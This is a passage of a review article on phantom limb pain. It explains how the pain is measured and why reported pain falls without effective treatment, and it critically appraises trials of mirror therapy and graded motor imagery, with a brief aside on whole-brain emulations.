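# Mirror therapy, graded motor imagery and virtual reality for phantom limb pain: the evidence, and what it implies for brain emulations

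## Phantom limb pain and how its relief is measured

Phantom limb pain is pain in a limb, or part of a limb, that a person has lost to amputation. More than half of amputees have it, it can last for years, and no drug reliably relieves it. Three treatments try to reduce it by having patients see or imagine a moving limb. In mirror therapy, a patient moves the intact limb while watching its reflection, which appears where the missing limb would be. Graded motor imagery prepares patients for mirror therapy in stages, with exercises in recognising pictured limbs and imagining movement. Virtual and augmented reality replace the reflection with a computer-drawn limb. Phantom limb pain is also relevant to whole-brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer models of particular brains detailed enough to reproduce their behaviour. An emulation without a body would lack nerve signals from every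 limb and might feel pain for similar reasons.

People describe phantom limb pain as stabbing, burning, throbbing, cramping or like an electric shock. *Making sense of phantom limb pain* (Schone, Baker and colleagues, 2022) quotes a person who lost an arm and a leg in a motorcycle accident and compared the pain to having the skin torn off the arm and salt poured on it.

Phantom sensation is any feeling in the missing limb that does not hurt, such as tingling, warmth, pressure, or a sense of where the limb is or that it is moving. About 80% of amputees have it. The line between phantom sensation and pain is blurred, since two people can report the same itch in a missing hand and only one call it painful. Residual limb pain is pain in the part of the limb that remains, usually near the cut. Infection, a badly fitting prosthesis, or a neuroma (a knot of nerve tissue that grows at the end of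 a severed nerve) can cause it. In one survey that Schone and colleagues cite, 33% of amputees named residual limb pain as their most troublesome pain and 24% named phantom limb pain.

Phantom limb pain and residual limb pain often occur together. Among 282 leg amputees in *Identifying discriminant factors between phantom limb pain, residual limb pain, and both*, 27% had phantom limb pain alone, 10% had residual limb pain alone and 31% had both. So about half of the people with phantom limb pain also had residual limb pain. Researchers who ask only about "pain after amputation" cannot tell which of the two a treatment has changed.

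### How common it is, and how long it lasts

Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, pooled 39 sets of data on 12,738 people and estimated the prevalence of phantom limb pain at 64%. Schwingler, Moman and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of postamputation pain and its subtypes*, estimated 53% after leg amputation, excluding studies confined to injuries. For military personnel, *A systematic review of the prevalence of postamputation and chronic neuropathic pain* reports 57%. These averages are fairly close, but the underlying studies vary widely, from 2% to 91% in the military review. Only ten of that review's 27 studies defined phantom limb pain, and only one stated the period its question covered.

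Estimates of how common phantom limb pain is depend heavily on the period covered. More amputees will report ever having had it than having had it in the last three months, and fewer still will report having it now. *The German adaptation of the Amputee Body Image Scale*, a German survey of 191 leg amputees, found phantom limb pain in 53.9% over three months. *The Efficacy of Graded Motor Imagery and Its Components* (Limakatso, Cashin and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 87% for pain at any time since the amputation.

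Studies based on medical records find much lower rates. Mieda, Asaka and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence of Clinically Documented Phantom Limb Pain During Hospitalization*, reviewed the charts of 298 patients at a Japanese hospital and found phantom limb pain in 10.4%. They covered only the first month or two after surgery and did not count cases where the notes were too vague to distinguish phantom limb pain from other pain. Ramsey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chronic Pain and Residual Limb Outcomes Following Primary Major Lower Extremity Amputation*, used a large network of electronic records and found phantom limb pain in roughly 18 to 25% of people in the five years after losing a leg. Records include only pain that a patient mentioned and a clinician wrote down, so these figures are best read as minimum estimates. Vague survey questions may inflate estimates. Limakatso and colleagues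 suspect that some respondents reported residual limb pain as phantom limb pain.

The prevalence of phantom limb pain also depends on which patients are sampled. *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations* reports that 58.3% of 360 respondents in the Heidelberg registry had phantom limb pain, with rates ranging from 43% after partial loss of a foot to 85% after amputation through the knee. Phantom limb pain is also more common in patients whose limb hurt before surgery. In the Japanese charts, Mieda and colleagues found a rate of 17.7% among patients who had been in moderate or severe pain before the operation and 1.5% among the rest.

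It seems that somewhat more than half of amputees have phantom limb pain in any period of a few months, and that most have it at some time. In survey data that Schone and colleagues reproduce, 42% of amputees had no phantom limb pain, 9% had mild pain, 32% moderate and 17% severe.

The usual course of phantom limb pain is in dispute. Aternali and Katz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding and managing phantom limb pain*, wrote that it tends to begin within a week of the amputation and then become weaker and less frequent in most people. Three years later Schone and colleagues, including Katz, concluded that it stays roughly constant for at least two years and perhaps for three and a half. The later review has the better evidence. Much of the case for a decline comes from people's memories of old pain, which are unreliable, or from surveys to which people whose pain has gone may not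 reply. Studies that follow the same people over time show little change on average, although some participants drop out and nobody has checked whether their pain differed from that of the others at the start. One such study, which Schwingler and colleagues cite, found phantom limb pain in 32% of Dutch leg amputees at six months and 27% at three and a half years.

Average pain can stay the same while many people's pain gets better or worse. Schwingler and colleagues also cite a survey of American veterans, on average 26 years after amputation, in which about half reported some improvement and the rest reported stable or worsening pain. Residual limb pain, by contrast, falls steeply in the first six months as the wound heals. Researchers who enrol people soon after surgery and don't measure the two kinds of pain separately could mistake this healing for an effect of the treatment.

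### Why drugs leave a gap

Clinicians usually try drugs first, but the drugs have done poorly in trials. Limakatso and colleagues (2023) summarise reviews in which memantine, gabapentin and amitriptyline showed no benefit over placebo. *Pharmacological Therapies for Pain Management in Patients With Amputation* (Leal, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) gathered 17 earlier reviews and found no statistically significant difference between any of the treatments it could compare. It is weak evidence about drugs in particular, because it mixes reviews of drugs with reviews of surgery, mirrors and virtual reality. But it includes a 2016 drug review by Alviar and colleagues, which covered 14 studies and also found the evidence inconclusive. That review listed drowsiness, dizziness and nausea among the side effects of gabapentin, and constipation and sedation among those of morphine. A treatment without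 such side effects would be worth having even if it helped only modestly. Aternali and Katz count more than 25 treatments for phantom limb pain and find none clearly superior to the others.

### What the scores mean

Nobody can observe phantom limb pain from outside, so trials depend on what patients report. In the simplest measure, patients rate their pain from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). On the visual analogue scale, they mark a point on a line between the same two extremes, usually 100 millimetres long. To compare the two measures, reviewers multiply scores out of 10 by 10.

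The Pain Rating Index comes from the Short-Form McGill Pain Questionnaire, which lists 15 words for pain, including throbbing, shooting, cramping and sickening. The patient rates each from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and the ratings add up to a total between 0 and 45. A high total can therefore mean that the pain is intense or that it has many qualities at once.

For this reason, a percentage fall on one scale does not translate into the same percentage on another. A hypothetical patient might rate shooting and burning pain at 3 each, and throbbing, cramping and exhausting pain at 2 each, giving an index of 12. If treatment removes the last three qualities but leaves the shooting and burning unchanged, the index falls to 6, a drop of 50%. The same patient's rating of overall intensity on the 0–100 pain scale might fall from 70 to 60, a drop of 14%. Percentages also depend on the starting point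 within a single scale, since a drop of 20 points is 25% from 80 and 50% from 40.

In their 2023 review, Limakatso and colleagues counted a difference of more than 10 points between treatment and control on the 0–100 pain scale as large enough to matter. Pain researchers also often count responders, people whose pain has fallen by at least 30% or 50%. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, because an average benefit of 10 points might mean that everyone improved by 10 points, which few would notice, or that one person in three improved by 30 and the others not at all.

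Schone and colleagues warn that researchers who measure pain intensity, frequency and duration and use several questionnaires can report whichever outcome came out best. They can guard against this by naming the main outcome before the trial begins. Limakatso and colleagues knew of no instrument validated for phantom limb pain, so no measure in use is the obvious choice.

### Why pain falls without an effective treatment

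If 20 people try a new therapy and their average pain drops, the therapy may have worked. But some of them might have improved anyway in the ordinary course of the condition. Regression to the mean is another, less obvious reason to expect a drop.

Pain goes up and down, and people tend to seek treatment, or to qualify for a trial, when it is up. A high score on the day of enrolment reflects partly a person's usual level and partly a bad day. The bad day is unlikely to repeat itself in full. If the average and the spread of scores in the population are the same at both times, and the two scores have a straight-line relation, then

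expected second score = population mean + correlation × (first score − population mean).

In an invented example, the population mean is 50, the spread is equal at both times, and the correlation between first and second scores is 0.6. A patient enrols with a score of 70. Without any treatment, the expected second score is 50 + 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 62, an improvement of 8 points, which is close to the 10 points that reviewers regard as important. The population as a whole has not changed, because people who started at 30 will on average have risen to 38. A weaker correlation makes the effect larger. At 0.3, the same patient would have an expected second score of 56. Averaging several days of scores before enrolment strengthens the correlation and reduces the false improvement.

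Expectation and attention can also reduce reported pain. A patient who has been told that a therapy works may feel less pain, or may report less to please the person asking. Regular sessions with an interested therapist can help in themselves, and an absorbing task distracts from pain while it lasts. Schone and colleagues note that any treatment may reduce pain in the short term, even in patients for whom earlier treatments had failed. These effects are a particular problem for virtual reality, which is designed to be engaging.

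### How a trial separates these causes

Researchers want to measure the specific effect, the improvement due only to a treatment's supposed active ingredient. The first tool for isolating it is randomisation, assigning people to treatment or control by chance. Natural recovery and regression to the mean then affect both groups about equally and cancel out when researchers compare the groups. In a trial of 20 people, one group can still end up with the worse cases by chance, so Schone and colleagues recommend balancing the groups on known factors such as residual limb pain.

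Randomisation does not control for patients' expectations if the control group carries on as usual. Controlling for them requires a sham, a procedure that resembles the treatment but lacks its active ingredient. The usual sham for mirror therapy is a covered mirror. The patient makes the same movements for the same time but sees no reflection. If patients find the covered mirror less absorbing than an uncovered one, the comparison still mixes the effect of the reflection with the effect of engagement.

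Participant blinding means that patients do not know whether they are receiving the real treatment or the sham. Assessor blinding means that the person who collects the scores does not know which treatment each patient received. When pain is self-reported, blinding the assessor does little unless the patient is also blinded, because the patient makes the measurement. The therapist who uncovers the mirror always knows which treatment is being given, and can unintentionally pass on enthusiasm to the patient.

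The result of such a trial is usually a mean difference, the average score in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. On a pain scale, a negative number favours the treatment. The difference is reported with a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that would include the true difference in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the trial. In an invented example, the difference is −12 and the interval runs from −20 to −4. Zero lies outside the interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But a benefit of only 4 points would also fit the data, so the result would fail the stricter test that Limakatso and colleagues applied in 2023, which requires the whole interval to show a benefit of at least 10 points.

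When reviewers pool several trials into one average, they also report I², the share of the variation between trials that goes beyond chance. By the convention in the same review, an I² of up to 25% is low, 25 to 50% is moderate and anything above that is high. The 64% prevalence figure has a narrow confidence interval, from 60 to 68%, but an I² of 96%. The average is precise, but the studies behind it measured different things in different people. A low I² can also be misleading, because two or three small trials can differ a good deal without raising it.

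The number needed to treat is how many people must have a treatment for one more to respond than would have responded to a sham. In another invented example, if 50% of people respond to the treatment and 30% respond to the sham, the difference is 20 in 100, so the number needed to treat is five.

GRADE is a system for rating confidence in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, patients or treatments that differ from the ones in question, and signs that unfavourable trials went unpublished. Evidence rated "very low" can still show a large average benefit, but the true effect may well be substantially different from that estimate.

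## Mirror therapy: the procedure and its trials

### The mirror box

Mirror therapy grew out of an experiment on ten people who had lost all or part of an arm. In *Synaesthesia in Phantom Limbs Induced with Mirrors*, Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran (1996) describe standing a mirror upright in the middle of a cardboard box with no top or front. The patient placed the intact hand on one side of the mirror and the phantom on the other, then moved the intact hand until its reflection lay where the phantom seemed to be, which made it look as though the missing hand had come back.

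Many amputees feel that their phantom is stuck in one position. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran suspected that the brain had learned to treat the limb as paralysed, because it kept sending commands to move and never received any sign that the limb had moved. They thought that seeing a reflection move in time with these commands might reverse this learning.

Patients first closed their eyes and moved both hands symmetrically, as if conducting an orchestra. Typically they felt the intact hand move while the phantom stayed frozen. They then opened their eyes, looked in the mirror and repeated the movements. Six of the ten now felt the phantom move. One of them, D.S., had felt no movement in his phantom for about ten years, and said that his arm was "plugged in again". When the researchers took the mirror away, the phantom froze again. Another patient, B.D., saw the hand move but could not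 feel it move, which frustrated him.

The mirror had a narrower effect on pain, relieving clenching spasms but not burning pain. Five patients had painful spasms in which the phantom hand clenched, in some cases so hard that the nails seemed to dig into the palm. The mirror relieved these spasms in four of them. One man, R.T., normally needed half an hour or more to unclench his phantom hand. On four occasions he tried for five minutes with his eyes closed and failed, then looked in the mirror and opened the hand at once. The relief lasted several hours, until the next spasm. Another patient, P.N., lost the tight feeling in her phantom fingers each time she used the mirror, but still felt the burning.

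D.S. took the box home and practised for 15 minutes a day. After a week his phantom was still paralysed whenever he was not looking in the mirror. Three weeks later he telephoned to report that most of the phantom arm had disappeared, leaving only the fingers and part of the palm, which seemed to hang from his shoulder. The phantom elbow was gone, and so was the pain he used to feel in it several times a day. Six months later the pain had not come back.

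The experiment is good evidence that seeing a limb move can make a phantom seem to move, because the same people felt movement with their eyes open and not with their eyes closed, often many times in a row. It is much weaker evidence about pain. The researchers did not score pain on a scale, did not use the same procedure with everyone and had no control group. They did try a placebo on one man, R.L., who strapped an electrical nerve stimulator to his intact arm after they told him it would end his spasms. He tried it five times and reported that it was useless, whereas the mirror worked all six times he used it at home. This was a clever check, but it involved only one person, who may have found the mirror more convincing than stimulation of his intact arm. Later trials tried to lower people's usual level of phantom limb pain, which is different from stopping a spasm for a few hours.

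### A session today

Therapists still use much the same arrangement, usually without the box. The patient sits with the mirror upright along the midline of the body, reflective side facing the intact limb, and keeps the residual limb out of sight behind it. A leg requires a fairly large mirror. Zaheer, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of phantom exercises on pain, mobility, and quality of life*, used one measuring 130 by 46 centimetres. They also kept the room quiet and had patients remove accessories from the intact limb, presumably because a watch or an anklet in the reflection would weaken the illusion.

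The patient then watches the reflection and makes slow, simple movements with the intact limb while trying to move the phantom in the same way. Finn, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Mirror Therapy for Upper Extremity Phantom Limb*, asked arm amputees to spread and close the thumb and little finger, bend and straighten the fingers, turn the palm up and down, and bend the wrist. Those who had lost the arm above the elbow also bent the elbow. Patients began slowly so that the phantom could keep pace with the reflection, and made larger movements as the phantom became more mobile. Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu, Erbahçeci and Alkan (2019), in *A comparison of the effects of mirror therapy and phantom exercises*, had leg amputees do ankle and toe movements, including clenching and spreading the toes. Patients finished by tensing every muscle in both feet, real and phantom,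 and then relaxing them.

A typical course is 15 minutes a day, five to seven days a week, for four weeks, but practice varies a lot. In the 11 trials of mirror therapy and related treatments that Limakatso and colleagues reviewed in 2023, sessions lasted 10 to 30 minutes and took place one to seven times a week, and treatment lasted from one day to six weeks. Some patients do every session with a therapist, while others learn the exercises in one visit and continue at home.

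### Who cannot use it

Mirror therapy needs an intact limb to reflect, so it does not work for people who have lost both arms or both legs. Zaheer and colleagues suggest virtual reality for these patients, since a computer can draw a limb without copying a real one, but note that its cost limits its use. Reflecting another person's hand may be a cheaper option. In the 1996 experiment, Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran tried this with two patients, using an experimenter's hand. Both felt the phantom move, although one found the feeling less vivid than when he moved his own fingers. However, both patients still had one intact arm, and the researchers were testing for sensations of movement rather than pain relief.

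Patients who cannot see the reflection clearly or follow the instructions are also poor candidates, and trials have usually excluded them. Zaheer and colleagues excluded people with visual, hearing, neurological or psychological impairments, and Finn and colleagues excluded people with traumatic brain injury, which is common among soldiers injured by explosions. The results therefore provide little evidence about amputees with several injuries at once.

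### What the comparison group changes

Trials of mirror therapy test different things depending on what the control group does. If mirror therapy does better than a covered mirror, that is evidence that seeing the reflected limb matters. A comparison with usual care tests the whole treatment, including the exercise and the therapist's attention, so it can show that mirror therapy is worth offering but not that the mirror itself contributes.

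Many trials have instead compared mirror therapy with another treatment, such as imagined movement or stroking the skin of the residual limb. These trials can show which treatment is better, but if the two do equally well, the result is hard to interpret because both might work or neither might. Leal and colleagues summarise a 2022 review by Xie and colleagues of ten mirror therapy trials. Only three compared mirror therapy with a covered mirror, one compared it with routine care with physiotherapy, and most of the others compared it with another treatment.

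### Trials against a covered mirror

The trial that made mirror therapy widely known was very small. In *Mirror therapy for phantom limb pain* (2007), Chan, Witt and colleagues randomly assigned leg amputees at an American military hospital to mirror therapy, a covered mirror, or imagined movement, in which patients closed their eyes and pictured the missing foot moving. All three groups had 15 minutes of treatment a day for four weeks. Scientific American reports that 22 patients were randomised, of whom 18 appear in the results, six in each group.

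All six patients in the mirror group improved, with a median fall of 24 points on the 0–100 pain scale. According to Hitti's report on the trial for CBS News, one patient improved and three got worse with the covered mirror, while two improved and four got worse with imagery. The control patients could then switch to mirror therapy, and four weeks later 89% of those who switched reported less pain.

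The difference between the groups is striking, but the trial had serious flaws. Chan and colleagues' trial has a score of 3 out of 10 in the Physiotherapy Evidence Database. The allocation was not concealed, so the person enrolling a patient might have known which group that patient would join. The groups were not comparable at the start, nobody was blind to the treatment, and too many patients were missing from the results. The crossover is weaker evidence than it seems, because no comparison group remained and many of the patients who switched were in more pain than when they enrolled, so some would probably have improved anyway. They also knew they were moving to the treatment under test.

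Ten years later Finn and colleagues tried to repeat the result in arm amputees. Two of the senior researchers, Pasquina and Tsao, had also worked on the first trial, so the replication was not independent. The team needed more than five years to enrol 15 men. Nine had mirror therapy for 15 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Three used a covered mirror and three imagined movement, and the researchers combined these six into one control group.

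In the mirror group, average pain fell from 41.4 to 27.5 on the 0–100 scale. Eight of the nine men improved and one got worse. The group's time in pain fell from about 17 hours a day to seven and a half. In the control group, average pain rose from 35.2 to 48.5, and the time in pain hardly changed. Five of the six control patients later completed a course of mirror therapy, and all five improved.

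Finn and colleagues report significance tests that compare each group with its own starting scores, not with the other group. A significant change in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ, especially when one has only six people. The control patients were meant to have 20 sessions, but all of them switched after 11 because their treatment was not working or their pain was increasing. Their results therefore cover about half as much treatment as the mirror group's. The paper also gives the mirror group's starting score as 44.1 in the abstract and 41.4 in the main text, and it wrongly reports the two control patients who improved as 20% of a group of six.

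Finn and colleagues also misread the 1996 experiment when they calculated how many people their trial needed. They took 60% as its response rate, but that was the share of patients who felt their phantom limb move, and only some of those patients had any pain relief.

Another problem is that in both trials, much of the gap between the groups arose because the control patients got worse. In Finn and colleagues' trial, the mirror group improved by about 14 points and the control group deteriorated by about 13, so nearly half of the difference came from the controls. This might be chance, since the groups were tiny, but the covered mirror could plausibly have made pain worse. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran noted that when a phantom is very painful, even trying to move it can increase the pain, and patients with a covered mirror spend 15 minutes a day trying to do so with nothing to see.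 If that happened, the covered mirror was not a neutral sham. The trials would still show that seeing a limb is better than making the same effort without seeing one, but they would overstate the benefit of mirror therapy over no treatment.

The two largest covered-mirror trials were in Britain and India. Brodie, Whyte and Niven (2007) gave 80 leg amputees a single session, 41 with a visible reflection and 39 without, and did not find that the reflection gave more relief. Finn and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own result to the single session. In India, Ramadugu and colleagues (2017) randomised 64 men equally to an open or a covered mirror, and later offered the open mirror to the controls. Theirs was one of the few trials in which the people collecting the scores did not know each participant's group. Limakatso and colleagues pooled these two trials with the two American ones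 and found an average advantage for the open mirror of about 4 points out of 100, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### Trials against other treatments

Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu and colleagues report by far the largest improvement. They studied 40 people in Turkey who had lost a leg below the knee through injury. Half did mirror therapy, and the other half did phantom exercises, in which patients put the intact limb in the position where they feel the phantom, then move both limbs in opposite directions and back, imagining the phantom's movement. Both groups learned the exercises in one session and continued at home every day for four weeks, with a phone call every other day and a weekly visit.

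Median pain fell from 70.5 to 7.5 in four weeks in the mirror group, and from 67.5 to 22 in the exercise group. Both groups kept improving. At six months the median was 0 in the mirror group and 6.5 in the exercise group, and no one scored above 11. Depression also improved more in the mirror group, where the median score on a 63-point questionnaire fell from 20.5 to 9 in four weeks, compared with 19.5 to 15 in the exercise group.

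At four weeks, the mirror group's advantage was 14.5 points, which is large enough to matter to patients. By six months it had shrunk to 6.5, mainly because almost nobody had much pain left. It is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the mirror, because the groups' exercises also differed. The mirror group exercised for a fixed 15 minutes, while the exercise group stopped as soon as the pain went away, or after 15 repetitions at most. The two groups also made different movements.

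The improvement in both groups is more surprising than the difference between them. Phantom limb pain changes little on average over several years, so 40 people would not normally become almost free of it in six months. These patients were young, took no pain medication and had no residual limb pain, which may have made them easier to treat. But they also knew which treatment they were having and reported their pain to a team that had been phoning them regularly, which may have biased their reports. If the treatment works this well, other teams should find similar reductions in pain, but mostly they have not.

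In *Mirror therapy for phantom limb and stump pain*, Ol, van Heng and colleagues (2018) studied 45 people in rural Cambodia who had lost a leg below the knee to a landmine, on average 23 years earlier. A third did mirror therapy for five minutes every morning and evening for four weeks. Another third had tactile therapy, in which a relative touched the skin of the residual limb with a stone, a wooden stick, a brush, a cloth and a feather while the patient looked away. The final third had both treatments.

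Phantom limb pain fell by 50 points with the mirror, 43 with touch and 62 with both. The confidence intervals extended about 14 points either way, so these results did not clearly differ. The improvement lasted for the three months of follow-up, although no patient used either therapy during that time. Natural recovery is an unlikely explanation after 23 years. Regression to the mean might explain some of the fall, but hardly 50 points of it.

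Residual limb pain fell just as much, by 62 points in the mirror group, which makes it doubtful that the mirror was responsible. There is no obvious reason why watching a reflected foot should relieve pain in the remaining part of the leg. Something that all the patients shared seems a better explanation. The research team had told them all that their pain involved changes in the brain and that stimulation could alter those changes. Families and local health workers helped with the treatment, and staff visited every week. Ol and colleagues accept that attention and explanation may have had some placebo effect, but nobody can tell how much without a group that received the attention and no treatment.

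The researchers also conclude that the combined treatment was slightly better than either alone, though not by enough to matter clinically. But patients who did not respond to one therapy crossed over to the other, and all of them then improved by more than 90%. The researchers counted these patients in the combined group for the main analysis. This removed failures from the single-treatment groups and added successes to the combined group, so the combination was bound to look better. The trial scores 2 out of 10 in the Physiotherapy Evidence Database.

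Tilak and colleagues (2016) compared mirror therapy with another treatment, transcutaneous electrical nerve stimulation (a mild current through the skin), in 26 arm and leg amputees in India. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran had used the same kind of device as a placebo, which shows how uncertain researchers are about what counts as an inactive control. *Traditional and augmented reality mirror therapy for patients with chronic phantom limb* (2018), a larger Dutch and German trial, found four weeks of mirror therapy no better than similar exercises without a mirror.

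More recent work has improved some of the methods. In *Effectiveness of mirror therapy on management of phantom limb pain*, Noureen, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) studied people who use a prosthesis. The assessor did not know which treatment each patient had received, and few patients were lost to follow-up. The trial scores 6 out of 10 in the database, twice the score of Chan and colleagues' trial. But the patients and therapists still knew which treatment each patient was having, as in all 11 trials that Limakatso and colleagues reviewed in 2023.

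### Adding phantom exercises

Zaheer and colleagues tested whether mirror therapy works better when combined with phantom exercises. They randomised 24 leg amputees in Pakistan to two groups of 12. Both groups had 15 minutes of mirror therapy and 20 minutes of ordinary physiotherapy a day for four weeks. One group also did 15 minutes of phantom exercises. These were much like the exercises in the Turkish trial, except that patients tried to move the missing limb as well as imagining the movement.

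On the 0–100 scale, pain fell from 44 to 33 after two weeks and to 23 after four in the group with the extra exercises. In the other group, it fell from 43 to 41 and then to 36. The difference at four weeks was about 13 points. The groups did not differ in mobility or in any aspect of quality of life except bodily pain.

This suggests that trying to move the phantom helps, but the benefit could also have come from the additional treatment time, since one group had 50 minutes a day and the other had 35. A fairer control group would have spent the extra 15 minutes on more mirror therapy or more physiotherapy. The same physiotherapist also assigned patients to groups and measured their pain. The result therefore justifies a better trial, but not a change in practice.

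The 12 people in the control group had mirror therapy and physiotherapy every day for a month, and their pain fell by less than 8 points.

### Does the dose explain the differences?

Some trials of mirror therapy may have had weak results because they gave patients too little of it. Limakatso, McGowan and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Evaluating mirror therapy protocols in phantom limb pain clinical trials*, looked for features that successful studies had in common. Of the 32 studies they gathered, they counted 21 as effective, meaning that pain had fallen by at least 50% or by 2 points out of 10. The studies differed in where patients were treated, what they learned beforehand, how they did the exercises, how often and for how long. Some features were common among the effective studies, but there was no generally agreed protocol.

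A review of this kind can't settle whether more mirror therapy is better. Its definition of success depends only on the fall in pain, so a study could count as effective even if its control group improved just as much. To find out, researchers would have to randomise people to different amounts of mirror therapy.

But comparing the trials that report changes in pain gives a rough idea. The table shows roughly how long patients were supposed to spend at the mirror in total, with pain on the 0–100 scale. The figures for Chan and colleagues and Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu and colleagues are medians, and the others are averages.

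| Trial | Time at the mirror over four weeks | Pain with mirror therapy | Pain in the comparison group | Last comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 7 hours | fell by 24 | worse in 7 of 12 people (covered mirror or imagery) | 4 weeks |
| Finn and colleagues | 5 hours | 41.4 to 27.5 | 35.2 to 48.5 (covered mirror or imagery) | 4 weeks |
| Ol and colleagues | 4 hours 40 minutes | fell by 50 | fell by 43 (touch) | 3 months |
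| Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu and colleagues | 7 hours | 70.5 to 7.5 | 67.5 to 22 (phantom exercises) | 6 months |
| Zaheer and colleagues | 7 hours | 43.3 to 35.8 | 44.2 to 22.5 (mirror therapy plus phantom exercises) | 4 weeks |

Dose explains little of the variation in these results. The Turkish and Pakistani patients had the same amount of mirror therapy, but the Turkish patients improved by 63 points and the Pakistani patients by less than 8. The Cambodian patients had the least therapy and improved more than most. Starting pain explains some of the gap between Turkey and Pakistan, because the Pakistani patients began at 43 and had less room to improve than the Turkish patients, who began at 70. But the percentage falls also differed widely, at about 89% in Turkey and 17% in Pakistan. Differences between the patients, the amount of contact with staff and patients' expectations seem more likely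 explanations than dose.

The Turkish trial's course of treatment lasted four weeks, like those of the other trials in the table, although Limakatso and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the trial did better than others because treatment went on for longer. The team did keep phoning and seeing patients after the first month, but less often.

Mirror therapy may still need a minimum amount of treatment to work. One session did not help in Brodie and colleagues' trial, D.S.'s phantom changed only after several weeks, and the two groups in Pakistan did not differ until after the second week. In Finn and colleagues' trial, it was clear by the tenth session whether each man's pain would go up or down over the full course. They suggest using this to decide when to stop mirror therapy and try something else. That seems sensible, since two weeks of mirror therapy costs little, but the rule is based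 on nine men and needs testing in a larger group.

The 2026 review *Mirror Neurons and Pain* describes a study by Darnall and Li (2012) in which 40 amputees treated themselves at home and reported less pain and better sleep. The study shows that patients can do mirror therapy without a therapist present, but because it had no control group, it doesn't show that the therapy caused the improvements.

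### Unwanted effects

Therapists often describe mirror therapy as safe, and it probably is for most people, but there is little evidence for this because hardly anyone has looked. None of the 11 trials in Limakatso and colleagues' 2023 review supplied data on adverse effects, and Leal and colleagues found no such data in the review by Xie and colleagues either. If a trial report doesn't mention side effects, there may have been none, or nobody may have asked about them.

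Hitti reports that two of the patients who had mirror therapy in Chan and colleagues' trial felt brief grief while watching themselves in the mirror. If both were in the original mirror group, that would be two of its six patients. The sight of a whole body might upset someone who has recently lost a leg, and a therapist could warn patients about this in advance.

Mirror therapy might also increase pain. One of the nine men in Finn and colleagues' mirror group ended with more pain than he started with, although his pain might have risen without treatment. The 1996 experiment provides better evidence that what a patient sees can hurt. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran used a gloved hand, turned palm up, to make a patient's phantom thumb appear to bend backwards. The patient winced and described a painful tug. Another patient watched her phantom finger bend the wrong way four times and felt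 it move without any pain. Therapists would not choose an impossible posture, but a reflection badly aligned with the phantom might conceivably cause some people discomfort.

D.S.'s shrinking phantom is harder to classify. He was pleased because his pain had gone, but someone else might be disturbed to feel fingers hanging from the shoulder. The change was still there six months after he stopped using the box.

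In the Cambodian trial, one patient developed a severe infection of the residual limb during the second week and dropped out. The patient was in the group that had both treatments, so a relative was pressing a stone, a stick and other objects against the skin of the residual limb twice a day. Ol and colleagues count only departures unrelated to the study as dropouts, so they evidently did not blame the treatment. They may be right, but they do not discuss whether the touching could have contributed. Researchers could deal with such cases by asking every patient in both the control and mirror groups the same questions about new pain, distress and skin problems at each visit, and publishing the answers even when they are all no.

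## Graded motor imagery: three stages and their trials

Mirror therapy is the last stage of graded motor imagery. Patients first spend a few weeks judging whether pictured limbs are left or right, then a few more imagining movements of their own limb. Lorimer Moseley, a physiotherapist in Australia, developed the method for people with complex regional pain syndrome, a disorder in which a limb becomes painful and often swollen, usually after an injury. These patients still have the limb, but moving it can hurt intolerably.

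Mirror therapy had eased pain in people who had recently developed complex regional pain syndrome, but not in those who had had it for a long time. Moseley (2004), in *Graded motor imagery is effective for long-standing complex regional pain syndrome*, suggested that moving the limb was too painful for them. He therefore tried exercising the brain's movement areas for four weeks before patients moved the painful hand. All 13 patients in the trial had developed the syndrome after breaking a wrist. Seven did the programme and six continued their usual treatment. Moseley estimated the benefit at about 20 points on a pain scale, where patients had started at around 45. The control patients improved by a similar amount when they did the programme later.

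### What patients do in each stage

For the left/right judgements, Moseley photographed a right hand in 42 postures and flipped the pictures to make matching left hands. Patients saw 56 of these pictures in random order on a laptop and pressed a button as quickly as they could to indicate whether each showed a left or right hand. They did this three times in every waking hour, which took about ten minutes.

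The task exercises the brain's movement areas because people seem to solve it by imagining moving their own bodies. Rierola-Fochs, Merchán-Baeza and Minobes-Molina (2022), in *Effectiveness of graded motor imagery protocol in phantom limb pain*, explain that a person first guesses whether the pictured hand is a left or a right, then checks the guess by mentally moving a hand into the same position. With practice the check becomes unconscious. Moseley cites two findings that fit this account. People with complex regional pain syndrome are slow to recognise the hand that hurts, and their response time for a posture depends on how painful they would expect it to be.

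In the imagined-movement stage, patients looked at pictures of the affected hand and imagined moving their own hand into each posture three times, aiming for accuracy rather than speed. An amputee does the same with the phantom, without contracting any muscles in the residual limb.

In the mirror stage, patients copied each of several simple pictured postures ten times with both hands while watching the reflection of the good hand. Moseley told them to stop if the pain increased. Each of the three stages lasted two weeks.

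Rierola-Fochs, Varela-Vásquez and colleagues (2021) adapted the programme for amputees in *Development and Validation of a Graded Motor Imagery Intervention*. They revised their version, called GraMI, until a panel of physiotherapists and occupational therapists agreed on it. Each stage lasts three weeks and gets harder every week. The pictures first show limbs in neutral positions, then in more varied positions, and finally doing everyday tasks. With the mirror, patients start with simple joint movements, then touch materials of different textures and temperatures, and finally handle objects.

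In GraMI, patients who find imagining difficult or painful can also watch videos of the limb first, imagine moving the intact limb, or picture the movement from outside, as if watching someone else. At the start of the mirror stage, patients are told not to try to move the phantom, because this might worsen the conflict between intention and sensation. In ordinary mirror therapy, by contrast, patients usually try to move it from the first session.

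### Why the order might matter

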